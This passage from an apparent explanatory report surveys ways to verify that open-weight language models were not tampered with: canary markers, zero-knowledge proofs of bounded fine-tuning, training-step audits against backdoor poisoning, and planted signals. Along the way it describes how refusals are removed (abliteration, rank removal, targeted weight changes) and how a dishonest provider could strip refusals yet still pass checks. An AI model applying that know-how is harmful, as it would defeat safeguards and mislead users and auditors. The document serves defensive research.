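The deception makes a separate tamper check more important because someone who downloads an altered copy without knowing its history may receive confident falsehoods. A wrong procedure may still be unsafe. Reviewers judged 6.9 percent of the defended models' outputs potentially more hazardous than a correct answer, compared with 1.3 percent of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and writes that a release would need a warning and a signal of where the model came from.

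A side experiment in the same paper comes much closer to a canary. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to begin its answers to certain prompts with a harmless marker, while simulating the removal of its refusals. On 101 new prompts in each of three training runs, the average probability of opening with the marker was 0.55 percent in the released model and 99.98 percent after a separately computed attack removed the refusals. Training without the simulation reversed the pattern, with probabilities of 78.31 percent before the attack and 0.14 percent after it.

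A marker like this would let a user test a copy with a few prompts, without the original weights. If one in 100 copies had lost its refusals, the others were untouched, and a single marked answer raised the alarm, about 65 percent of alarms would be correct. Using several prompts could raise that percentage.

But the experiment covered one model and one way of removing refusals. It did not show whether quantisation or harmless fine-tuning would set off the marker or erase it, or whether the marker would survive a tamperer who knew about it.

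## Proofs that a fine-tuned model changed only as declared

Fine-tuned weights do not match the publisher's signature on the original release, even if the customer asked for the fine-tuning. The mismatch shows only that the model changed, which the customer already knows. It would be more useful to know whether the update stayed within the limits its maker declared. The customer could check this by comparing the two sets of weights, but a company that sells access to a fine-tuned model usually keeps the weights secret.

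*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (April 2026) proposes a way to check, without revealing the weights, that a model differs from a trusted original only within a declared class of changes. It calls this assurance fine-tuning integrity. The company demonstrates it with a succinct model difference proof, which is much shorter than the model and quick to check.

### Proving something about hidden weights

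A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a commitment to each set of weights, a short value that hides the weights but prevents the company from substituting others later. The verifier, perhaps a customer or an auditor, then sends the company a random challenge. The company can always meet the challenge if the statement is true and will almost certainly fail if it is false.

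Earlier zero-knowledge proofs covered the whole training process, which is very slow. Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring*, mention one that took 15 minutes per training step for a network with about 10 million weights. A model difference proof ignores the training and considers only the change it produced, Δ = *W** − *W_0*, where *W_0* is the original and *W** the updated model. It can certify three kinds of limit:

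- **Size.** The square root of the sum of the squared changes, ‖Δ‖, is at most ε. The program gives every change a random plus or minus sign, adds them up and checks that the total is not too large. It repeats this with many sets of signs.
- **Rank.** Each matrix's change is the sum of at most *r* simple pieces, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. LoRA updates have this form.
- **Number of changed weights.** At most *k* weights differ. The verifier picks a random multiplier for every weight, and the weighted totals of the two models must differ by exactly the amount that the declared changes account for. A separate proof shows that there are no more than *k* of these, without revealing which weights they affect.

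### A rank-one update to a 4 × 4 matrix

Suppose a company changes a 4×4 matrix by adding the product of the column *a* = (1, 0, 2, 1) and the row *b* = (3, 1, 0, 2). These eight numbers determine all 16 changes.

| | Original *W_0* | Change Δ | Updated *W** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 8, 3, 1, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 4, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 0, 3 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1, 6, 2 | 6, 2, 0, 4 | 6, 3, 6, 6 |
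| Row 4 | 2, 0, 1, 5 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 5, 1, 1, 7 |

The program turns each matrix into a polynomial, using the weights as coefficients:

*P_W*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *W_ij* · *x^i* · *y^j*,

with rows and columns numbered from 0. The column becomes *f*(*x*) = 1 + 2*x*² + *x*³ and the row becomes *g*(*y*) = 3 + *y* + 2*y*³. The company commits to all four polynomials, and only then does the verifier pick a random point, say *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. The company reveals the four values there, with proof that they match the commitments: 1,820 for the original matrix, 2,840 for the updated one, 17 for *f* and 60 for *g*. The matrices differ by 1,020, which equals 17 × 60, so the update passes.

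If the company had also secretly raised the second weight in row 2 by 1, the difference would be 1,026 and the check would fail. The company could not adjust *f* or *g* to make the check pass, because it committed to them before it knew the point. A real proof uses a point from a number system with about 10^77 values. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a change whose rank is too high then has less than a 1 in 2^243 chance of passing.

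The verifier learns that the change has rank at most one, but not the updated weights, the column or the row. The four revealed values do leak a little information, since each gives an equation that the hidden numbers must satisfy. A full zero-knowledge proof would hide these four values too.

The equation has to hold exactly, so rounding could cause false alarms. When someone merges a LoRA adapter into 16-bit weights, the computer rounds every result, and the rounded change usually no longer has low rank. The company would have to keep the adapter separate or prove something about the unrounded weights.

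### Cost and reliability

The largest test in the revised paper used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. An earlier version of the paper gives figures for a transformer with 7 billion weights.

| | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Transformer, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size of proof | 1.7 MB | 3.8 MB |
| Time to make it | 6.2 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Time to check it | 10.5 milliseconds | 310 milliseconds |

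The 7-billion-weight model is about 56 times as large as GPT-2, yet its proof took only a third longer to make, so the two versions probably did not measure the same thing. The GPT-2 prototype also simulated the cryptographic commitments, and a complete system could be slower. The files released with the 7-billion-weight test contain artificial weights of the right shapes instead of weights from a real model. The paper describes proofs for models with 70 billion weights or more as an engineering challenge.

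The size limit looks less reliable than the other two. According to the earlier version, the check rejects almost every change that is more than 10 percent over the limit. The alarm threshold in the paper is

τ = ε√(2 ln(2*m*/δ)),

where *m* is the number of random totals and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at one in a billion, τ is at least 6.5 times ε, whereas a change 10 percent over the limit typically produces totals of about 1.1 times ε. It would set off the alarm less than once in a million attempts. The printed proof misses this because it uses a formula for the probability of large totals as if it applied to small ones.

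The paper also argues that changes without a special structure cannot have short proofs unless those proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions. The argument as printed does not establish this, because its verifier can see both sets of weights and could count the differences without any proof.

The rank proof has its own root of trust, because its type of commitment relies on people to honestly generate a set of public values in advance. Other types of commitment avoid this, but their proofs are larger and slower to check.

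A certificate also covers only the weights the company committed to. A dishonest host could commit to one model and run another, so the customer would still need something like hardware attestation to check that the running model is the committed one.

### What a limited change can do to refusals

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* acknowledges that its method limits how far the weights move, not how the model's behaviour changes. But it argues that these limits would make an attack harder, because removing safety training typically takes coordinated changes across several layers or large changes to particular weights.

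This is doubtful for rank limits. Abliteration usually makes a rank-one change to each matrix, and the limit applies to each matrix separately, so even the strictest limit that permits LoRA would allow it. A tight limit would stop some other edits. Wei and colleagues raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90 percent by removing about 2.5 percent of the ranks in Llama 2 chat models. That is roughly 100 ranks per matrix in the smaller model, while LoRA typically uses ranks of 4 to 32.

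Limits on the size of the change and on the number of changed weights have a similar problem. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which refusals fell sharply within five steps of training on ordinary instructions, and five steps usually move the weights very little. It also reports that changing a specific 3 percent of the weights destroyed safety, while changing a random 3 percent had a negligible effect. A limit on the number of changed weights would treat both changes the same. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* found that models whose weights had moved similar distances could differ greatly in how well they kept their general abilities.

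The limits also need some slack, or they would reject honest updates. The paper suggests running the planned fine-tuning several times and setting the size limit at two to three times the change observed. It suggests a rank limit of up to twice the rank used in training if the method is not known in advance. Whoever makes the update can use this slack to make undeclared changes.

The paper does not claim to certify that the safety-critical weights are unchanged. A verifier can set a different limit for each matrix, but the proof that only a small number of weights changed deliberately hides which ones. Even a certificate that specific weights had not changed would offer limited assurance, because the freezing experiments showed that a model can lose its refusals while the weights thought responsible stay the same. One reason, according to *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*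 (2026), is that restricting weight updates alone cannot keep a model's internal activations from shifting.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), from October, comes closer to certifying what a model does. The company commits to its trained weights before the auditor chooses texts to evaluate them on, so it cannot train the model to do well on those texts in particular. A zero-knowledge proof then shows how the committed model scored. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though they covered only parts of the computation. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The proof does not cover texts the auditor did not choose, so it could miss a hidden trigger.

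### Repeating the training steps

Proof-of-Training-Steps (*PoTS*; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) checks the training process instead of the result. It is meant to catch a developer who reports training on clean data but secretly adds examples that plant a backdoor. After each training step, the developer gives an auditor the new weights and the exact recipe, including the batch of data. The auditor starts from the previous weights, repeats the step for the last layers only, and measures how far the result is from the developer's. If the distance is larger than honest runs would produce, the auditor treats it as evidence of cheating.

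Leaving out the earlier layers does not affect the result of a single step, because the updates to the last layers depend only on the starting weights. Over several steps it does, because the developer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay fixed. Detection did get worse when Seddik and colleagues checked several steps at once.

Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. When about 10 percent of a batch was poisoned, checking only the final layer showed a clear difference in most of the models. In Llama 3.2 1B it did so only at 50 percent, even though 10 percent was enough to make the model refuse 56.4 percent of ordinary requests containing the trigger. Checking a few more layers helped. The check was up to three times as fast as training. It also detected one to three extra poisoned steps that the developer had not reported. The researchers report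 distances rather than detection and false-alarm rates, so it is hard to say how often the check would be wrong in practice.

The auditor needs the weights, the training data and identical hardware, and the method works poorly with LoRA, which does not change the last layers' original weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a related system that supports LoRA. It records hashes during training so that an auditor can later rerun selected parts, and its tests included models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Both methods establish that the developer followed the declared recipe. If the declared data trains a model to comply with harmful requests, the check still passes, and someone has to read the data to find the problem.

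### A planted signal that fine-tuning took place

Zhang, Pal and colleagues address the opposite worry, that a provider takes a customer's money and returns the model unchanged. With their method, vTune, the customer adds a few training examples in which the prompt ends with one unusual phrase and the answer starts with another. After the fine-tuning, the customer sends about ten prompts with the first phrase and checks the answers for the second.

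In the main tests, these examples made up about 0.5 percent of most of the seven datasets, and the models' performance on the intended tasks hardly changed. Fine-tuned Gemma and Llama 2 models usually gave the planted answer more than 90 percent of the time, though one Llama model trained on Japanese news did so only 36 percent of the time. The customer accepts the result if the model gives the planted answer to at least 10 percent of the prompts. For most datasets, a provider that guessed the most likely phrase without training on the data would pass with a probability of about 10^−40. The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the planted answer every time.

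Passing the test is weaker evidence that the provider used all the data. In one experiment, five planted examples were enough for a model to learn the phrase completely. If a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 50 planted ones, a random tenth of it will contain about five, so a provider that trained on only that tenth might still pass. Zhang, Pal and colleagues also note that the test cannot distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning or confirm the number of training rounds. The test would also miss additional changes, because a provider could carry out the requested fine-tuning, remove the model's refusals as well, and still return a model that gives the planted answer.
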